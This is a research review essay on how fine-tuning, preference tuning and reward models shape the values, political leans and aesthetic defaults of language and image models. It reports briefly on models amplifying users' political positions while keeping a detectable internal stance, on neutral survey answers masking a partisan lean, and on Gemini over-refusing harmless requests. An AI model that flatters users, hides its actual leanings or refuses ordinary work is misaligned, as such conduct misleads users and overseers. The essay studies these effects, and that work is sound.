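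Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. On immigration, a small Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. When trained instead on Alpaca, a set of computer-generated instructions and answers, it became 15 points more likely to answer supportively and hardly more likely to answer neutrally. These shifts matched the training data, in which 72 percent of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca answers were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach values. WildChat's answers came from a model that OpenAI had already tuned, so the preferences of OpenAI's raters may have reached the new model without any new ratings.

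Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference tuning on popular datasets then changes values very little, but their figures are more mixed. Most of the shifts they list are small. On climate change, however, a common form of reinforcement learning raised the probability of a supportive answer by 20 points, and SimPO, a relative of DPO, raised it by 27. On immigration, SimPO raised it by 18 points, slightly more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had.

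Their explanation for the small shifts is persuasive, though. In these datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually take the same position and differ in length, tone or style. A rater who picks the clearer of two answers supporting immigration doesn't reveal their own view of it. When the researchers wrote pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, DPO raised the probability of supportive answers on immigration by 53 points. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. Reinforcement learning barely moved it in either direction, although a weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

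In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues tested how far a balanced dataset can undo a model's lean toward one group's values. They used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They built training sets in which 0 to 100 percent of the answers matched the first group's majority. On the questions covered in training, all three base models exaggerated whatever imbalance the data contained, but they did so less when they reasoned before answering.

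The researchers also started from versions of Llama that they had fine-tuned to lean toward one party. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on balanced answers, brought each version back to about even. DPO on balanced answers left them close to where they started, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to reach balance. A developer who recruits a balanced panel and uses DPO could therefore leave most of an existing lean in place. Leans from pretraining may respond differently, and the results may not carry over to ordinary conversation because the test used multiple-choice questions.

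*RoleConflictBench* (2025), which examined how models reason about situations in which two social roles conflict, also found large changes between training stages. In family situations, benevolence accounted for 37 percent of the values in the base version of the open model OLMo 2, 64 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 83 percent in the final version. Values such as power and pleasure were consistently absent across the models in the study.

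Training may change what a model writes but leave its internal workings much the same. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Llama model and concluded that alignment training had left the model's partisan structure intact. If so, a tuned model could give neutral answers to a survey and still show a partisan lean in other tasks.

### Whose opinions reward models match

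Neither love nor freedom belongs to one group of people, so the agency and communion results do not show whose views a reward model favours. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the opinions of 60 American demographic groups on 493 survey questions. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages:

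share of answer c = exp(score of c) / sum of exp(score) over all answers

The match with a group is 1 − d/m, where d is the distance between these percentages and the group's real answers, and m is the largest possible distance.

The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of group. On a second dataset, PRISM, the match with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the groups tended to rank in a similar order across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The order was most consistent for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and much less consistent for ethnicity (0.3). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

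This order may simply reflect how divided each group is. If a reward model gives all the answers to a question similar scores, the formula produces nearly equal percentages. The model will then look closest to the most divided groups, even if it doesn't favor their views. Checking whether the best-matched groups are also the most divided would help settle this.

Elle also tried to move the models toward particular groups by adding a description of a person, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question and answer that revealed membership. The effects were statistically significant but small (0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the target groups better without these additions. On a test of stereotypes, the additions made two reward models more likely to favour stereotyped sentences and one less likely. Telling these seven models whom to represent did not replace training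 on that group's judgments, but most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may respond better.

### Survey comparisons, old and new

Elle's survey questions came from a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and co-authors, who compared language models' answers with American polls. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, summarise the study as finding that the models' answers disproportionately matched those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. Elle's ranking is almost the reverse, but it is based on reward models' scores rather than language models' answers. Elle also cites a 2024 study by Ryan and co-authors, on the unequal effects of alignment around the world, in warning that training toward an average user can flatten the diversity of people's views. Another 2024 study found that five GPT models fall close to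 English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the World Values Survey map.

More recent models can come closer to a country's opinions by predicting them than by giving their own answers. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the models' answers to those of the people surveyed, compared with asking in English without naming a country. That baseline prompt gave distances between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative numbers in the table mean the answers moved further away.

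| Version of the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the local language, names no country | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| Says the user is from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Asks the model to answer as a person from there | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Asks how a person from there would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

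Writing in the local language hardly helped, and for Qwen it made the match worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three prompts that named a country. Answers improved most on religion, gender roles and work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. Even at its best, GPT-5.4 closed only about a fifth of the distance. Part of the remaining distance was unavoidable, because a model that gives one answer cannot match a country whose people disagree.

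A model's survey answers may not predict how it advises someone who has already taken a side. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions in November 2026. On public policy, three models adopted and amplified the user's position, one overrode it, and two declined to give a verdict. All six could argue either side forcefully when asked. One model followed the user's politics almost perfectly, yet a simple classifier could still identify from its internal activity which side the model itself took, with 88 percent accuracy against a baseline of 53 percent. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training, but raters' judgments are only one part of training.

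### The instability objection

These comparisons assume that a model has fairly stable values for a survey to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, dispute this. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions from international surveys and changed details that should not matter, such as whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

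Indirect tests also gave unstable results. The models rated job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Requiring a model to explain its rating significantly changed its apparent preference on three of six cultural dimensions.

Khan and colleagues also found that prompts could not reliably make a model answer like people from a particular country. With their best prompts, the models' answers were on average 1.9 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. Part of that gap may come from the method, because national averages tend to lie near the middle of a scale while a model has to pick one option. They also found that a match on one or two cultural dimensions was weak evidence of a match on the others. The same was true of the countries themselves, so the objection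 applies to any survey that uses one or two dimensions to infer the rest.

Khan and colleagues' most striking example concerns a study by Mazeika and colleagues, who made GPT-4o choose between two options and reported that it values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they forced a choice, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. They conclude that the apparent ranking is largely a product of how the question was asked. That may be right, but the neutral answers could equally be a habit from training that hides a preference, and neither format alone can show which explanation is correct.

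### What survives the objection

Some findings hold up when the wording changes, and Khan and colleagues do not claim that cultural evaluations are worthless. Nguyen and Ahmad gave 12 models ten survey questions in 30 versions that varied the tone and the description of the respondent. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. With the neutral tone, the other ten, including Chinese models, all fell in the half of the map that represents self-expression values. On average, a friendly or combative tone moved them further in that direction. Zhang and colleagues found a similar lean in free-form answers to everyday requests, so multiple-choice questions cannot fully explain it.

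The models were less consistent on the other axis, where six of the ten fell on the secular side and four on the traditional side. Their exact positions are also unreliable, since a change of tone moved the French model Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. Claims that a particular model matches Swedish or Canadian values therefore deserve little trust.

Nguyen and Ahmad also report that noise exceeded the cultural signal in 42 percent of cases. Their "signal" is the spread between models, so this shows that models are often hard to tell apart. It does not undermine the finding that the models lean in the same direction, because models with very similar values would produce the same result.

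The difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models is also fairly robust. It appeared across 54 versions of the question, though these differed only slightly, and in the language models' own word probabilities. The training experiments by Bhatia and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues used the same questions before and after training, so odd wording is unlikely to explain the direction of a change, though it could affect the size. Elle's ranking of groups is less certain because the main experiments used only one question format.

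Even if the finding that models lean toward self-expression values withstands the objection, surveys of finished models cannot show whether that lean came from the web, example answers or raters.

### Children's stories

Creative writing can reveal assumptions that a survey misses, because the writer has to fill in details that nobody asked about. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a story about a talking animal whose gender the prompt did not give. The animal said "I must go to the river", or named a farm, kitchen or store instead. The researchers also varied the animal and the randomness of the output, and recorded the main character's pronouns in the 23,800 resulting stories. They compared the results with 1,327 stories by readers of the online magazine The Pudding, who had completed almost the same sentence about a river.

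| Stories | Neutral pronoun or none | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |
| Models, river | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| Models, all four places | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% |

Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write a feminine character. That figure includes settings that the human writers were not given. In the river setting alone, the models were about five times less likely to do so. They also wrote fewer masculine characters there than people did, but when they gave the animal a gender, it was feminine only 8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people. Across all four settings, only eight of 3,400 stories about bears had a feminine bear.

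The researchers suspect that developers use neutrality to guard against gender bias. If so, this has removed more feminine characters than masculine ones, and a parent generating bedtime stories would rarely get a heroine. The models differed widely. OLMo 3 avoided gender in 85 percent of its stories, while GPT-5.1 made 65 percent of its characters masculine, compared with 40 percent for OpenAI's older GPT-4o.

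The study doesn't show whether human feedback caused any of this, because it tested only finished models. Finkley and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining data or model design could explain the differences. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh says that most of the models are proprietary, "so we can only poke at them from the outside." OLMo is an exception. *RoleConflictBench* compared three training stages of OLMo 2, and anyone could give those same stages the story about the bear. If the base model wrote more feminine bears than the later versions, the change would have come from tuning. Comparing the versions before and after preference tuning would then show how much of the change came from preferences rather than example answers.

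## What happens when a user asks for something the raters disliked

Preference tuning can nearly erase a style that 40 percent of raters like, but a user can still ask for that style, just as a parent can ask for a story about a female bear. A default does less harm when an explicit request overrides it, so it matters whether tuned generators follow requests their raters would dislike.

### Requests for ugly pictures

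*Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the position paper that objected to HPSv3's filtering of disagreement, tested this with pictures that most people would call flawed. People sometimes want such pictures. Dada artists, for example, used deliberate ugliness to confront the horror of the First World War.

The researchers took 300 captions from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and randomly picked two to four visual qualities for each, such as lighting, colour, clarity or emotion. The developers of another reward model, VisionReward, had described for their raters what a bad picture looks like on each quality. A language model worked those descriptions into the captions, so a plain street scene might become dim, smeared and gloomy. Each generator drew one picture for the plain caption and one for the altered caption.

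A generator that follows the altered request should produce a much less attractive picture by ordinary standards. The table shows how far the HPSv3 score fell between the two pictures, with both scored against the plain caption. A larger drop suggests that the generator did more of what the user asked.

| Generator | What its developers tuned it for | Drop in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | starting model | 3.2 |
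| DanceFlux | general taste and matching the prompt | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux | following complex prompts | 2.8 |
| Flux Krea | the taste of one design team | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | starting model | 5.2 |
| the same, tuned on PickScore | general taste | 2.8 |
| the same, tuned on GenEval | following prompts | 4.9 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | starting model | 4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 | general taste | 4.2 |
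| Nano Banana | undisclosed (Google's commercial generator) | 9.4 |

DanceFlux, a version of Flux tuned with Xue and colleagues' method, barely changed its pictures when the request was altered. A large vision-language model also judged which of the two pictures better fitted the altered request, and its judgments closely matched people's in a check. About 64 percent of the time, DanceFlux's picture for the altered request fitted it no better than its picture for the plain request. Flux Dev had probably already been tuned somewhat for looks, so the comparison may understate the effect.

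The other generators complicate the argument. The judge found that the version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore had no significant drop in how often the altered request produced the better fit (p = 0.57). That version did significantly worse on the two other tests, which measured how attractive its pictures remained. The judge counted even a slight advantage as success, so a generator could pass by following the request only slightly.

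Playground's score fell about as much as Stable Diffusion XL's, but from a higher starting point. One of the tests compares only the final scores, so a generator that draws everything more attractively will appear to follow the request less well, even if its score falls just as far. But the judge found Playground less successful than Stable Diffusion XL, so some of its loss on that test is probably real.

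Flux Krea did better than Flux Dev even though its developers had tuned it on preferences. They started from an earlier, untuned version of Flux, followed their own taste instead of an average one, and wanted to avoid the usual "AI look". Nano Banana moved furthest and also made good conventional pictures, but Google hasn't published enough for outsiders to know why. The evidence counts much more against heavy tuning toward an average taste than against preference tuning in general.

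### Reward models that prefer the wrong picture

Guo and colleagues also gave several scoring models the altered request and both pictures, and checked whether each model scored the better-fitting picture higher. BLIP, like CLIP, only matches pictures to text, while the others were trained on human preferences.

| Scorer | Trained on preferences | Chose the better-fitting picture |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | no | 97% |
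| CLIP | no | 91% |
| PickScore | yes | 85% |
| HPS, first version | yes | 84% |
| ImageReward | yes | 76% |
| MPS | yes | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | yes | 57% |
| HPSv3 | yes | 38% |

BLIP's result shows that even a fairly small model can interpret these requests. HPSv3, whose annotators were mostly under 40 and had to pass a test of agreement with artists, did worse than chance. In most pairs, the picture from the altered request was the right answer, so a scorer that favored murky pictures regardless of the request would also have done well. On a measure less sensitive to this imbalance, BLIP scored 0.89 and HPSv3 0.39, where 0.5 is chance.

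The older reward models did much better than HPSv3. PickScore was right as often as GPT-5, a general-purpose model. PickScore's developers built it from CLIP, and preference training appears to have lowered CLIP's accuracy by about six percentage points. Accuracy fell with each version of HPS, from 84 to 57 to 38 percent. Developers can apparently train a model on what people like without losing much of its ability to recognise an unusual request, but this doesn't happen automatically.

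The results were similar for emotions. Guo and colleagues had Nano Banana draw happy people and then edit each picture so that the person looked angry, fearful or sad. They tested whether the scorers would pick the picture that matched a description of the negative emotion. HPSv3 picked the angry face 19 percent of the time, the fearful one 32 percent and the sad one 44 percent. BLIP's figures were 96, 79 and 95 percent.

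The happy face was always the original, so HPSv3 may have scored it higher partly because it was unedited, as with the LAION predictor in Xu's tests. But editing alone would not explain why HPSv3 did so much worse on anger than on sadness.

The generators showed the same pattern. The researchers wrote 30 neutral prompts, added one of four emotions to each, and used BLIP to score how clearly the face showed that emotion. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces, better than Flux Dev's 0.50. For angry faces it scored 0.27, compared with 0.51 for Flux Dev and 0.84 for Nano Banana. A user who asked DanceFlux for an angry person often got a neutral or even cheerful one.

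HPSv3 also gave photographs lower scores for flaws that the photographers had probably intended. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 real photographs with features such as grain, blur or extreme exposure, and had a generator make a clean version of the same subject. HPSv3 was given a description that specified the flaw, but still scored the clean version 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for effects that imitate damaged film. The flaw is not the only difference within each pair, because one picture is a photograph and the other is generated. The gap remained large when the researchers used only generators whose pictures look less polished.

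### The case for a pleasing default

Guo and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that the qualities they asked for are technical faults and have little to do with art. They answer that only lack of clarity might count as a fault, and that photographers use even blur on purpose to convey movement or mood. The second is that pleasing most users is a practical choice. They answer that developers shouldn't sacrifice users with unusual needs to please the majority, and that Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image already serve both groups.

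The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general taste when the user hasn't specified anything. They object when general taste overrides what the user wrote, and having a pleasing default doesn't justify that. If someone asks for a frightened face and gets a smile, the generator has failed at its task, even if the smile is pretty.

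A developer could still argue that such requests are rare and that serving them takes effort better spent elsewhere. The experiment can't show whether this is true, because a language model wrote the altered prompts from a list of rating criteria. It would help to know how often illustrators, film-makers and other users ask for such pictures and give up.

### When the system rewrites the request

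A generator that follows prompts perfectly will still disappoint a user if another model has changed the prompt first. Urman and colleagues audited three commercial systems, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4. The full WORLDVIEW benchmark contains 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds helped write the original requests, and native speakers checked the translations.

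The systems often added things that had little to do with the request. DALL-E 3 placed "an opposition politician in Australia" in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground. When asked for a person doing sports in Egypt, it added the pyramids. All three systems repeated certain words for each country, such as "pyramid" for Egypt and "alps" and "chalet" for Switzerland.

To measure this, Urman and colleagues found the ten words that most distinguished each country's rewritten prompts from the rest, then counted how many of the 280 requests gained at least one. For the Swiss and Nordic prompts, between 77 and 96 percent did, even though the requests covered subjects as different as housing, immigration and crime. For the United States, Germany and Romania, the added words were more general or appeared mainly where they were relevant.

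Some added detail is reasonable. A user who writes "a lawyer in Finland" presumably wants a picture that looks Finnish, and Urman and colleagues don't treat a large change as a fault in itself.

Finding stereotypes in the rewritten prompts doesn't prove that rewriting puts them in the pictures, because the image model might have produced them anyway. To test this, the researchers took prompts about the United States, Britain, Australia and India, and gave both the original versions and those rewritten for GPT-Image to two open generators that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2. They then compared a vision-language model's descriptions of the resulting pictures.

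With each generator, between 13 and 15 culturally distinctive words became significantly more common after rewriting, and only one or two became less common. The Australian pictures gained kangaroos and outback scenery, and the British ones gained pubs and cobblestones. The average score for how heavily a few distinctive words dominate, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux.

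India was a partial exception because both generators drew bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, while rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Turning off the rewriting would therefore remove only some of the stereotypes. Across all three commercial systems and all countries, 33 to 46 percent of the distinctive features in the pictures were also distinctive in the rewritten prompts. The rest may have come from the image models.

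The researchers used only English prompts for the main test because a prompt's language can itself affect the images. *SoS* (2026) found that image models often respond to surface features of a prompt's language, and that the resulting pictures are frequently stereotyped. A smaller test on Switzerland compared prompts in German, French or Italian with English prompts before and after rewriting. Rewriting still had an effect separate from that of language, adding details such as lederhosen and fondue.

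This is good evidence that rewriting can add stereotypes, but the size of the effect in everyday products is uncertain. The rewritten prompts in the causal test all came from GPT-5.4 nano, a small model that the researchers chose partly to save money. A larger model might add fewer stereotypes. The audit also can't show where the rewriting models' stereotypes came from, which could be web text, raters or the developer's instructions.

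Outsiders can study how a system rewrites prompts only if the company reveals the rewritten versions. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's system in their study, but around March 2026 it stopped returning the rewritten prompts while continuing to rewrite them.

Refusals are easier to notice, and they were also uneven. DALL-E 3 refused 72 percent of the political prompts about mainland China, 66 percent of those about Taiwan and 52 percent of those in Ukrainian about Ukraine, compared with less than 17 percent for English-speaking countries. Each figure is based on only 20 prompts. OpenAI's newer system refused far less often, and Imagen refused none of the prompts.

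### Google's pictures of people in 2024

Rewriting a prompt can also add variety that the user didn't request. DALL-E 3 expanded the prompt "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, and three children who were Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. Many users might welcome this default, since image generators otherwise tend to show White people. It becomes a problem if the system adds the same variety when the context rules it out.

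Google faced this problem in February 2024, three weeks after it added pictures of people to its Gemini app. Gizmodo (2024) reported an outcry over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gemini's apparent refusal to draw White people. Google disabled the feature on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google wanted a request for football players, for instance, to produce a range of people because it had users all over the world. Its tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse pictures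 of any particular group.

Raghavan mentioned only "tuning", so it's unclear whether training, prompt rewriting or both caused the fault. Either way, users couldn't see any instructions and had to infer the policy from the pictures. They noticed quickly because the pictures contradicted well-known history. Subtler effects are easier to overlook, such as a koala behind an Australian politician or a smile on a face that should look worried.

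Raghavan also wrote that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. Guo and colleagues want models to follow requests about taste in the same way. Google wanted to widen what users saw, whereas tuning on average taste tends to narrow it. In both cases, the developer's preference overrode the user's request or its obvious context.

### Do users adapt to the model?

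Guo and colleagues think generators also influence users' taste. A generator that keeps returning polished pictures implies that users' own taste is wrong, and may gradually shift it toward the majority's. They call this "reversed alignment", because the users become aligned to the model. They also borrow the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple number, such as a step count, replaces the richer value it was supposed to measure. For pictures, the number would be the reward score.

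Their experiments involved no users, so reversed alignment is still a hypothesis for images. Researchers have studied something similar in writing, where they can compare what people write with and without AI suggestions.

Several experiments found that people who use the same kind of assistant produce more similar work. In one, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a base language model, or with OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was tuned on human feedback. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes this experiment as among the first of its kind. The essays became more alike when people used InstructGPT, but not significantly so when they used the base model. This suggests that tuning matters, though OpenAI had also trained InstructGPT on example answers, so raters' preferences may not be the cause.

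The effect depends on what the assistant does. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write creative metaphors. Some worked alone, some received AI-generated metaphors, and others thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it. The table shows each metaphor's average similarity to the others written on the same topic under the same conditions. Higher numbers mean less variety.

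| Condition | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helps explain the writer's own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI-generated ideas made the metaphors of both native and non-native speakers more alike. AI help with the explanations left the metaphors almost as varied as before, but made the explanations more similar in style. Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than the native speakers'. This difference nearly disappeared when AI supplied the ideas, but the change was not statistically significant.

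Editing may be more harmful for longer texts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 100 people and compares essays edited by people with essays edited by language models. The models' edits changed the meaning as well as the style, and different models pushed the essays in the same direction. If that holds generally, switching to a different company's assistant won't restore much variety.

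*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) adds that variety falls as more people in a population use AI, even though the average quality of each person's work rises. Individual users therefore have little reason to stop. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, independent evaluators generally rated writers as more creative when AI had supplied the ideas. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), however, describes the controlled studies as only "partial support" for the claim that language models make writing more uniform.

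### A pull toward Western style

Greater similarity doesn't show whose style prevails, which Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) examined in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

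The first food the AI suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Participants could keep typing, and most Indians still chose their own subjects, but their descriptions changed more. An Indian participant writing about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another who used the suggestions called it "a time filled with happiness and warmth".

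The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when both groups used AI. Indians who used AI moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans who didn't, while Americans who used AI moved 0.12 closer to Indians who didn't. A simple classifier correctly identified whether an Indian or an American had written the leave request 83 percent of the time when the writer didn't use AI and 60 percent when they did. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because the number of errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

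These results are less certain than the published significance levels suggest. The similarity tests treated every pair of essays as separate evidence, although each writer appears in many pairs. Indians also kept more AI text, which made up 53 percent of their essays compared with 42 percent for Americans, and this could explain some of the difference in direction.

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first without an AI draft. For the other two, they could edit an AI draft, one deliberately direct and the other deliberately indirect and apologetic. The researchers counted softening phrases, such as apologies and polite requests, per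 100 words.

Without AI, the Japanese emails contained more of these phrases than the American ones. The direct draft lowered the Japanese count by 3.7 per 100 words, while the apologetic draft raised it by only 0.2. For Americans, the apologetic draft raised the count by 4.9 and the direct one lowered it by 0.5. Both groups moved toward whichever draft they received, and they moved furthest when it went against how they usually wrote.

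This follows almost directly from how little people edited, since on average at least 87 percent of the words in the final emails came from the draft. Sakai and colleagues also chose drafts that differed as much as possible, and they analysed only people who had requested both, which was 97 percent of the Japanese participants but only 64 percent of the Americans. Some of the Americans wanted to write in their own words. In practice the mismatch may be smaller, because the models produced more indirect drafts when the prompt was in Japanese.

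The Western pull that Agarwal and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on the assistant's style. An assistant with Japanese habits would presumably pull American users toward a Japanese style. But English-speaking developers make many of the most widely used assistants, so the pull in everyday use is probably stronger toward Western styles.

Both experiments measured what people submitted in a single session, so they don't establish reversed alignment, which requires people's own standards to change. Two other studies offer some signs that this can happen, though neither concerned taste in pictures. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* cites one in which work remained more uniform after people stopped using AI, and Sakai and colleagues cite one in which biased writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on social issues.

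Telling users about an AI's values can make them rely on it less. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Indian and American experiment with 149 new participants and again found that Indians relied more on the suggestions. Some participants first saw a chart of "the AI's values", based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions. The share of AI text in their essays fell by an average of 20 percent. Most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so the warning may have worked mainly by making people more careful.

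Writers can also tell the assistant to leave their style alone. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) tested five language models on 1,490 texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. The models removed 71.5 percent of the distinctive politeness phrases, such as "Respected Sir", and 37.1 percent of the distinctive vocabulary. Telling the models to preserve cultural expressions reduced these losses by only 29 percent.

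## Judging when steering becomes imposition

If a writing assistant pulls Indian writers toward American English, its developer may not fix this by steering less, because models also carry values before anyone tunes them on human judgments. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew only Western weddings, and an early version of GPT-3 summarised Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. A developer who releases such a model unchanged has chosen to pass on whatever values were common on the web.

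This is the strongest defence of steering. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) makes a similar point about internet platforms during the Covid-19 pandemic. The platforms wanted to direct people to reliable health information, but people disagreed about which information mattered, so the platforms had to make controversial choices about what to show. Lazar concludes that there is "no 'neutral' path".

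The defence shows that developers are answerable for a model's defaults whether they steer or not, but not that any particular steering is acceptable. Every school has to teach in some language, but that doesn't justify punishing children who speak another one. Tuning can also leave users with fewer options, as when DanceFlux lost much of Flux Dev's ability to draw angry faces. The defence is therefore stronger for steering that changes a default than for steering that removes an option.

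### Fair principles for people who disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory would be unlikely to persuade everyone else of it by evidence and reason, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value, as the philosopher John Rawls observed. Building AI on that theory would impose it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination. Gabriel therefore looks for principles for AI that people could accept as fair even though they disagree about how to live.

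One possible basis for judgment is an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are Gabriel's main example, since thinkers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all defended them. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, such as physical violence, and give little guidance beyond that. For example, a ban on torture doesn't help decide what a bride should wear. Rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have less support. People can also agree on words but disagree about their meaning. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that converged on principles such as fairness and privacy but interpreted them differently. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation.

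Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. They would probably want AI to be safe. Gabriel suggests more tentatively that they would also want it to be open to human control and to benefit the worst-off. The thought experiment also helps with matters of taste. Someone who didn't know whether they would belong to the 60 percent who prefer painted wedding pictures or the 40 percent who prefer photographs would probably reject tuning that produces paintings 98 percent of the time. But they might accept paintings as a default if they could still ask for a photograph. This method is weak because nobody has actually agreed to anything, and whoever runs the thought experiment supplies the answers.

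Voting avoids this problem because real people endorse the result. In Gabriel's view, their endorsement can make the principles legitimate as well as justified. But the same opinions can produce different murals under different voting rules, and somebody must first decide who votes and on what. Gabriel acknowledges that this could lead to an endless regress.

Gabriel's approach is more helpful for setting limits on what AI may do than for choosing among customs and tastes. Gabriel also thinks it would be wrong to tie AI too closely to present morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices and ours may be making similar mistakes. This argument counts against methods such as CultureRL, which treats a country's most common survey answer as correct.

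### What diverse raters can correct

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a wider range of raters would make models more accurate as well as fairer. They draw on three ideas from the philosophy of science:

- Knowledge is spread among people. A company that asks only its top managers about its weaknesses will get a poorer answer than one that asks staff at every level.
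- Comparing points of view reveals blind spots. During the pandemic, social scientists and managers of retirement homes noticed problems that medical experts had overlooked.
- Social position affects what people notice. Primatologists long emphasised the role of males in animal hierarchies, and the active role of females became clear only when more women entered the field.

González Barman and colleagues argue that letting raters' moral values into the process need not make its results less objective. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, they say that knowledge is never free of values, because people have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. On this view, a result can still be objective if it comes from an open discussion among people with different perspectives, or if it is balanced across a range of values. Douglas allows this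 range to exclude extreme positions, such as racist ones.

The case for diverse raters is convincing when a judgment can be right or wrong. In the DIVE study, a diverse panel flagged many biased images that professional policy raters had missed. Raters in Japan and Iran noticed missing rituals that a check against the prompt would not have caught. But if one person likes glossy pictures and another likes grainy ones, neither has missed something the other could point out. Adding raters can then show how opinion divides, but not which taste is right.

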